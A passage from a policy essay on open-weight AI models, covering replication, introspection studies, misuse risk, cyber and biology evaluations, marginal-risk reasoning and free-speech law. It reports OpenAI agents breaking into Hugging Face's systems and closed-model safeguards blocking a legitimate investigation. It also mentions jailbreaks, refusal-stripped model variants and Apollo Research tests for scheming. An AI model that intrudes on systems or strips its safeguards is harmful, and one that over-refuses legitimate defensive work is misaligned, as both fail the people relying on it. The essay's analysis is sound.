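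Many scientists already use open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to remove false matches, such as "Gemini" the constellation, and papers that only mentioned a model. That left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, reporting research that used a language model. Among those from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight family. Among papers that used several families, 87.2 per cent used at least one open-weight family.

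These scientists may not have chosen the models for their openness. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices in the single-family papers, while the share of papers using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent in 2026. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that a paper with an author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1 per cent chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent for papers with no visible link to China. But papers with an author at a Chinese institution were slightly less likely to use any other open-weight model, at 15.0 per cent against 18.5. If openness had attracted these authors, you would expect them to have favoured the other open models too.

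Dunivin could not separate the effects of price, performance, language and habit, but a scientist's reason for choosing a model hardly matters for replication. If she picks Qwen because it is cheap, others can still download the same model and repeat her work, as long as she records the version and how she ran it.

### Can a model report on its own workings?

Research on whether models can describe what happens inside them shows how public weights help. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the pattern that represents a particular concept to the internal values of closed models as they ran. The models sometimes reported that something was unusual, and occasionally named the concept. If models could do this reliably, inspectors could learn about a model's internals just by asking it.

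*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open-weight models from seven families. Ferrara altered something inside the model in some runs but not others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model's answers were better than chance. Yet in two of the models, a simple program that read the internal values could detect the change with 75.0 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. When Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, it did so almost perfectly, which suggests that the test would have detected this ability in the other models if they had it.

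He could do this without asking any developer for permission. He counts at least five other groups that took up Lindsey's question within months, and they don't all agree. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, based on finding internal components that influence whether a model reports an alteration and where it says the alteration is.

Ferrara's result does not refute Lindsey's, because his largest model had 15 billion weights and a bigger model might have an ability that his models lack. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares the behaviour of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok with mechanisms inside Llama and Qwen, and cannot confirm that the same mechanisms operate in both groups. Scientists can replicate a method on any open-weight model, but they need access to a closed model to check a claim about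 it.

### What only publication provides

An evaluator with white-box access to Claude could run Ferrara's experiment on it, but she couldn't let everyone who doubts her result repeat it. Each of them would need Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic might have withdrawn the model by then.

With public weights, a sceptic can repeat an experiment without asking anyone, even ten years later if somebody has kept a copy. Her findings are also more credible when they support the developer, because the developer had no say in who did the work.

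A researcher who can download a model's weights still needs enough computing power to run it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, runs widely used open-weight models and gives researchers free access to their internal values. These researchers don't need to hold the weights themselves, but they benefit from publication because, if the service turned one of them away, she could look for another host or rent computers and run the model herself.

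For most scientific purposes, it would probably be enough for companies to deposit old versions with several universities and make an enforceable promise to admit any qualified researcher.

### Where data and documents would help more

Developers who publish weights often reveal little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2023 survey with thirteen companies and a revised list of questions. IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish the weights of their main models, averaged 81 out of 100. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also do, but averaged 30, below the average of about 41 for all thirteen companies. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

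*What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines 41 model releases, or groups of related releases, and counts how many of 24 disclosure requirements about early training each one meets. The open-weight models met 5.19 on average, and the ones that qualified as open source or reproducible met 16.07. Developers have to reveal more to qualify for the second group, so it should score higher, but the gap is large. No open-weight entry met more than 10 requirements, and every entry in the other group met at least 14.

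How useful public weights are depends on why someone wants to inspect the model. They are most useful to scientists who study finished models. They also help a clinic that depends on a model, because the clinic can test it on its own cases and know that it won't change the following week. If the clinic wants to know whether the model learned from patients like its own, it needs a description of the training data.

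A defendant like Corey Pickett could use public weights to test a model that had produced evidence against him, but he would still need the laboratory's records of the version and settings it used. A rejected loan applicant would gain very little, because she needs the bank's reasons rather than the weights.

Public weights help outsiders measure what a model can do, but they do not replace the company's records, which a regulator can examine whether or not the weights are public.

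Publishing the training data may expose private information. It also gives copyright holders proof that a developer used their work, which has already discouraged some developers from publishing. But a developer that keeps its model's weights private can still describe its data without releasing every document, and it can publish its test methods, its known failures and the limits of its safety claims.

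## What do public weights make possible besides inspection?

A developer that publishes a model's weights for scientists to study gives up most of its control over what everyone else does with the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can obtain them, users can change them more freely, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run them privately. The developer can't take them back, and it can't easily see what people do with them.

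### What a developer can no longer do

Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could do this because it oversees the system that requests to Claude pass through. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

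A company that runs a closed model can also fix it for every customer at once, and often needs to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can change their models in response. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to switch to it.

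Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because people can alter the weights until the model stops refusing. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version like this. A Hugging Face search for the usual name of such versions finds more than 8,000 models. Someone who lacks the skill to remove a model's refusals can therefore download a version that someone else has altered.

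It is hard to control who has a model's weights. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but people were soon passing copies around on file-sharing networks.

Users gain privacy from this loss of control. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) mentions that people can host an open-weight model privately, without sending any data to its developer. This can help a hospital keep patient records on site, but it can also help a criminal hide his plans from the police.

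A developer can't undo a release, so publishing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than holding back a harmless one, which delays its benefits but which the developer can correct by publishing the model later. This doesn't make releasing a model wrong, since publishing a book is final too. It is a good reason to wait when somebody is using the time to test the model or prepare for its release, and a weaker reason when nobody is.

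How long such a mistake matters depends on the danger. A model that can exploit this year's software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as people fix those flaws, but a model that can help someone make a virus stays dangerous until people have a defence against the virus, which may take years.

### What slows the spread

Like Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 is far too large for an ordinary computer. The Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026 with 750 billion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Even compressed to one byte per weight, it takes up about 750 gigabytes, more than twenty times the memory of the best graphics cards for home computers. The American government tested this compressed version on data-centre chips in the cloud.

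Renting is cheap, though. AISI used developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of having various models attempt a long attack on a simulated company network. A full-length attempt would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The size of these models mostly stops people from running them in private and pushes users towards companies that host models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers could arrange some monitoring with those companies, since a specialised host knows which models it is running. This would catch careless misusers, but more careful ones could rent general-purpose computers and load the model themselves, or choose a host that doesn't monitor its customers.

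In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*. If this continues, the size of today's largest models will delay private use of their abilities but not prevent it.

Lack of skill also slows people down. Someone with a model that can write malicious software still has to choose a target, get into its network and profit from the attack without getting caught. But models increasingly supply these skills too, so this obstacle shrinks as they improve.

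### How far behind are open-weight models?

People who want a dangerous capability without safeguards may also have to wait until an open-weight model has it. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of general ability. It reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

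AISI measured the gap in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged in difficulty from what a technically minded beginner could do to what requires over ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

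GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in its tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

An American comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a gap of about six months in general ability and four in hacking. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models.

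| Who measured what | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | The best at an earlier date | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
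| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best at an earlier date | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in hacking ability appears to be closing in AISI's figures, but Epoch AI's October figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, falls within AISI's range for 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so it is too early to say which way the gap is moving.

The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 92.9. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. Public questions may appear in a model's training data, and a test on which every good model scores near the maximum can't show which is best. The private test is probably a better guide to what people could do with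 a model.

AISI thinks of the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders have a few months to find and fix flaws with the help of the best closed models before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. This helps only defenders who have access to the closed models and use them. AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

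### What testers found in GLM and Kimi

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It also seemed less likely than other open-weight models to be redirected by instructions hidden in an email or a document. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software without an openly malicious purpose.

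GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so these results are weak evidence of how useful GLM-5.2 would be to someone making a weapon.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a starker result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI's experience with the browser tasks may explain part of the difference, since a model may refuse only when someone announces a crime.

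AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and reported the results a few days before Moonshot published the model's weights. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

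On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access and tells it to. A real company might resist better than the simulated one, which had no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The testers call their results preliminary.

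CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who runs a private copy can remove the refusals. For an open-weight model, a developer mainly needs to know what the model can do once it stops refusing.

### Marginal risk and the Inkling tests

A model that can explain how to pick a lock adds little to the risk of burglary if anyone can find the same explanation with a web search. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger of misuse beyond what people can already do with closed models and older technology. We could write this as

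marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured how much risk open-weight models add to what people can already do without them. A study might show that a model gives dangerous answers without checking whether the same information is available in a library. They thought the evidence was too weak to settle the question for several kinds of misuse, so they didn't conclude that open-weight models are safe. They expected the answer to change as models and society's defences improved.

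How much an open-weight release adds to what an attacker can do depends on what we compare it with. A closed model with the same ability isn't a real alternative if it refuses his requests, so counting it as one would understate what the release adds. If he can easily get around the refusals, the closed model is a real alternative until the developer fixes the problem or bans him.

The American AI company Thinking Machines used marginal risk to decide whether to publish the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test.

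The company's own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. They also tried many other kinds of harmful requests, some involving tools. They paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages, using images and sound as well as text. This pairing can show whether a model refuses too much as well as too little. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

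Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people thinking about suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage its work or recognise when it was being tested. They found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, and no safeguards that were meaningfully weaker than those models have.

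Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

The fine-tuning test was the most important of the three because someone misusing the weights would fine-tune them. The outside testers also make the company's account more credible. But the company's post gives no scores, so readers have to take its word for what "in line with" means. Others can still test the model themselves, since the weights are public.

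Even if the tests were perfect, they would show only that Inkling is about as dangerous as models people can already download, not how dangerous those models are. A model could easily pass such a test if someone else had just published something reckless.

### When small additions accumulate

Suppose that ten companies publish a model one after another, and each release adds 10 per cent to the risk left by the one before. Each company can truthfully say that it made only a small difference. But after ten releases, the risk is

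1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. The numbers are made up, but the problem is real. If everyone compares a new model with the latest models, the standard can get weaker with every release that meets it.

A defender of judging releases by their marginal risk can answer that a release need not add any risk. If each new model is no more dangerous than those already available, even ten releases add none. This is right in principle, but nobody can measure these risks to within 10 per cent, so a company could increase them by that much and honestly report that its tests found no material difference.

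One remedy is to compare every release with the same fixed baseline. For example, the risk on an agreed date could be set at 100, with no release allowed to raise it above 120. If the first release raises it to 110 and the second would raise it to 121, the company behind the second has to make its model safer or keep the weights private.

The company might reasonably complain that its competitor has used up half the allowance. A fixed baseline also goes out of date. If hospitals improve their security, a rule based on the old figures may forbid a release that would now do little harm.

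With an absolute ceiling, there is no allowance to share out. The rule might forbid publishing any model that enables an amateur to make a dangerous virus. Someone still has to decide which abilities the rule covers and how to test for them, but a company can't meet this standard by showing that its model is similar to a competitor's.

Suppose one company breaks the rule and its model spreads everywhere. Stopping a second company from publishing an equally dangerous model would then prevent little additional harm, and people would lose the second model's benefits. It might still prevent some harm, because the second model could be cheaper to run or easier to use. Marginal risk measures how much difference the second release makes, but not whether the level of risk is acceptable. Judging that also requires a ceiling, which does the most good before anyone has crossed it. Whether the second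 company would be to blame for any harm is a separate moral question.

Thinking Machines partly accepts this. It says that showing a model doesn't extend dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. It expects to need a different approach as its models approach the best available, but it hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify each step towards publishing a model's weights.

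### Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, Hugging Face had to find out what they had done. CBS News reports that the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked part of the investigation because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. The Next Web names GLM-5.2, the model that had refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

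This is a strong example for advocates of open weights. Investigating an attack involves many of the same steps as carrying one out, so a safeguard that filters requests by content will sometimes block investigators. A closed developer could give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but a company under attack may not have applied for it and can't wait long for approval. Keeping weights private also didn't prevent this attack, which came from agents that a leading closed developer was running.

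Unlike Hugging Face, an AI company, most victims of cyberattacks don't have staff who know how to run very large models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast.

Papadatos's point about speed matters most after a fix is published but before people install it. Firefox is open source, so a fix can appear in its public code before it reaches users' browsers. A skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version, which used to require scarce expertise.

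AI models have made the expertise needed to turn software fixes into attacks much less scarce. In an Anthropic study, Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes without help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code wasn't available. Anthropic's public models could build some too when the company switched off their safeguards.

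These were closed models, so Anthropic could still restrict who used them in this way. But in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. The attacks would require only one click from the victim. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and knew that it was good at exploiting them. It had announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

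Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and each fix can protect many people. A browser developer that repairs one flaw protects everyone who installs the update. If developers delivered fixes as soon as they published them, attackers would have little time to exploit the flaws. But many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they can't update quickly, or at all.

Publishing a model's weights makes the most difference to people who couldn't already use a comparable closed model, such as a small security team that no developer has vetted, or a criminal who can't get past the safeguards or fears getting caught. It makes less difference to large software companies, which can usually get access to a closed model, and to the some attackers who can already get round its safeguards. It is unclear whether the security team or the criminal gains more, and even Thinking Machines,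 which has an interest in publishing, calls the net effect on security uncertain. Attackers probably have the advantage at first, particularly against organisations that are slow to install updates, but defenders may reduce that advantage as they fix old flaws.

### Is biology different?

Amodei fears that AI will give attackers a much clearer advantage in biology, because a defence takes so long to organise. In his post for Anthropic, his best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development, and he counts even that as taking several years. A browser developer can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but somebody has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to people willing to take it.

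This argument works only if a model helps someone succeed in a laboratory, where knowing the right answer may not be enough. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic code.

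Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were also consistent with no benefit or a much larger one.

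This trial is better evidence than a quiz because people had to do the work by hand. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists. But only about nine people across both groups finished the series, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, or about the stronger models released since. And it measured how much AI helps, rather than how much publishing a model's weights adds to that help.

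Developers didn't wait for such a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that publishes the weights can't rely on such safeguards. It would need to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering the training data, which Thinking Machines considers promising but unproven.

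### Harms on record and harms in prospect

Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who haven't consented to them. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented, although there are few reliable figures on how common or severe they are. AI companies have also reported that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI tools in cyberattacks.

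Not all of these cases involve open-weight models, and it is hard to know how many do. Companies can report what they see on their own systems, but nobody can watch every private copy of GLM-5.2. A shortage of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that misuse of open-weight models is rare, and it isn't evidence that misuse is common.

The attacks that GLM and Kimi carried out for testers harmed nobody. They show what a person could do with these models under certain conditions, but not how many people will try or how often they will succeed against a defended network. A pandemic started with the help of an open-weight model is still a projection, and the trial with novices is one reason to doubt that the models of 2025 could have made one much more likely.

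Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies behind Nvidia's open letter want protections to respond to demonstrated harms. This is reasonable for scams, because they are common and people can already commit them with existing models, so withholding one more model would achieve little. It is a poor rule for a pandemic virus, because the first demonstration could kill a great many people and the weights that made it possible would still be in circulation.

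## Is there a separate right to publish a powerful model?

A developer could accept every objection to the argument from inspection and still publish its model's weights. People are generally free to publish what they write, share what they discover and give away what they own, without having to show that anyone needs it. If publishing a model falls under one of these freedoms, whoever wants to stop it must justify doing so.

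In Hohfeld's terms, the developer would have a liberty to publish its weights and a claim against government interference. Nobody else would have a claim to receive the weights. Such a right would protect both Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3 and Anthropic's decision not to publish Claude's weights.

### The encryption cases

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. People who think the amendment covers model weights usually cite two cases that began in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon.

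Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method he named Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. Under later rules, posting such code on the internet counted as exporting it, since foreigners could download it.

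Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one in his favour in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers write source code for one another much as mathematicians write equations. Code lets them state a method exactly, and colleagues can compile it to test whether it works. Bernstein had plainly written Snuffle's code to explain an idea, since it filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything without a component he had left out.

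The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The judges answered that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it has some function. They pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this shouldn't give the government power to license speaking. They expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs.

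The judges also objected to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence if an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no clearer standard. No deadline applied once an application reached the President, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. The majority held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, which stops people from speaking instead of penalising them afterwards.

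Nearly five months later, the Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that more judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said he might need a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

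Even the Sixth Circuit's ruling in Junger's case, the more generous of the two, wouldn't support distribution without limit. The court held that what code does matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government has to show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them, and national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether it did so here.

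### Do weights communicate ideas?

Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) extends the argument from code to models. A model encodes patterns and knowledge from its training data, so on this view it communicates ideas, and restricting its release interferes with the freedom of the people who made it. Open Future also relies on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Open Future accepts that governments may restrict releases in proportion to the danger, but thinks they should have concrete evidence first. It compares a release to a book about setting up a biology laboratory, which it thinks should not be banned because a few readers might go on to explore dangerous substances.

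Alan Rozenshtein, who also co-wrote *Open-Access AI*, thinks this misreads the encryption cases. Programmers learn ideas by reading source code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading a model's weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), he argues that people use weights mainly to make a machine do something. He thinks the withdrawn Bernstein opinion shows only that something can be code and still be speech, which is a much weaker claim than the slogan "code is speech".

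He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Giving someone a new padlock to take apart might be the best way to explain it. But if that makes handing over a padlock speech, then robbing a bank is speech too, because it is a very effective way to teach bank robbery. Anything conveys information about itself, so conveying information can't be enough to earn protection as speech.

This argument is persuasive about people who download a model to run it, but scientists often use weights to communicate. When a researcher publishes a small model so that others can check her claims about what happens inside it, she is doing roughly what Bernstein did when he published code for his colleagues to test. Rozenshtein considers a similar objection, that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings. He replies that the main use of weights is to run the model. This seems right about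 Kimi K3 but wrong about some models that scientists build to study. A test based on main use might therefore protect the publication of many research models but not of the most powerful ones, which is nearly the opposite of what defenders of unlimited distribution need.

Other writers focus on the rights of people who read a model's output. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that Americans have a right to encounter information and judge it for themselves, whether or not a human wrote it. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) reports that a judge who faced a version of this question in 2025 was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. The case settled without resolving the question.

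Even if a model's output is speech, most people can read it through a company's service without having the weights, as Rozenshtein observes. EFF argues that freedom of expression requires access to the tools themselves. This argument has some merit, because a government can silence people by controlling their tools. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, even though ink and paper are not themselves speech. An article in Lawfare concludes that laws restricting language models should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply.

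The purpose of the restriction matters. If a government banned a model because it criticised the president, the ban would be an attack on speech, whether or not model weights count as speech. Banning a model because it can break into hospital computers would instead be meant to prevent the break-ins. We protect speech largely because listeners can think about it and reject it, which patients can't do with an attack on their hospital's computers.

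### The printed-gun case

The most important recent ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files from which a 3D printer can make working firearms, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give residents who aren't licensed manufacturers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun. The company sued, arguing that its files were speech, according to the opinion attached to its *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026).

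On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the claim. It agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code involves communicating ideas. The judges said courts should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code communicates, if anything. Purely functional code gets no protection. Otherwise, they observed, laws against spreading computer viruses would be suspect.

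Defense Distributed lost because it hadn't explained what its files were or what they expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The court did not decide that files for printing guns can never be speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, if they can show that their code is expressive.

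The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the ruling created a split between appeals courts over when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposing brief on 25 November, and by early December the justices had not decided whether to take the case (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). No American court appears to have ruled on model weights.

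If a court applied the Third Circuit's test to Kimi K3, Moonshot could say that it publishes the weights partly for researchers. The court would probably ask what the weights communicate that a technical report couldn't. Moonshot could point to scientists who study the model's internals, but that answer wouldn't cover the much larger number of people who download the model to write software.

Even a developer without a right to publish might have a right to fair treatment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they classify government restrictions on releasing models as a prior restraint. If that classification is correct, a licensing system would need the safeguards that the Bernstein majority found missing, such as clear standards, short deadlines and prompt court review. Governments should provide these safeguards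 in any case, because officials who can refuse a licence without giving a reason can do so to punish a critic.

Freedom of speech also includes some freedom not to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may be unconstitutional for this reason. A company that persuaded a court to treat its model weights as speech might then resist a law requiring it to open them to inspectors. People who care most about inspection therefore have reason to be wary of defending publication as free speech.

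### The bird-flu papers

Scientists need to publish their methods so that others can find mistakes and build on their work. A dispute in 2011 and 2012 concerned how far the freedom to publish extends when the results could help someone cause a pandemic.

Two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the roughly 600 recorded human cases of H5N1 had been fatal, but the virus hardly ever spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin, which had put a bird-flu gene into the 2009 pandemic virus, sent its paper to *Nature*.

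In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members argued that a mistake could be so catastrophic that precaution should come first. They wanted the government to send the omitted details privately to scientists and health officials who needed them.

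Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other virologists replied that the details were the useful part. They said laboratories that monitor sick birds would need to know which mutations to look for, since the virus could acquire them naturally. They also argued that other scientists couldn't check or extend an experiment without knowing how the teams had done it.

The private arrangement might have satisfied both sides, but nobody managed to set it up. It was unclear who would qualify or who would decide, and American laws on exports and freedom of information obstructed it. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva said they preferred full publication after a delay. The American board then examined revised versions of both papers. Fouchier's revision made clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. In March the board voted unanimously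 for publishing Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods and mutations included. Fouchier had also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest.

The journals withheld nothing in the end. The virologists had argued that publishing these particular details would do more good than harm, and the board came to agree after weighing the same benefits and harms, though its vote was divided in one case. People sometimes treat the outcome as a victory for the freedom to publish, but few of the virologists had claimed that scientists may publish anything at all. If Fouchier had found a simple way to make the virus in a kitchen, the same reasoning could have supported leaving the method out.

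The papers described how to make a virus, but a reader would still have needed a laboratory and a lot of skill to make it. A model's weights are more like the virus itself, because whoever receives them has the finished product. Nobody in the dispute argued that Fouchier could mail samples to anyone who asked. Virologists do share samples, but only with laboratories that can contain them. By this comparison, freedom of inquiry gives a developer a strong claim to publish papers about how it trained a model and what the model can do, but a weaker claim to distribute the model.

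The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because a virus can escape and spread by itself, while a file does nothing until somebody runs it. It is also unfair to scientists who study models. A good virologist could rebuild Fouchier's virus from his paper, but no university could rebuild K3 from a description, so scientists who have only a paper can't check much of what it reports. Freedom of inquiry therefore supports giving competent scientists access to the model. In 2012 the lack of any way to share with selected people counted in favour of sharing with everyone. Developers and governments that want to avoid the same choice over a dangerous model would be wise to set up a way to share with selected people before they need it.

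### Owning a gun and owning a model

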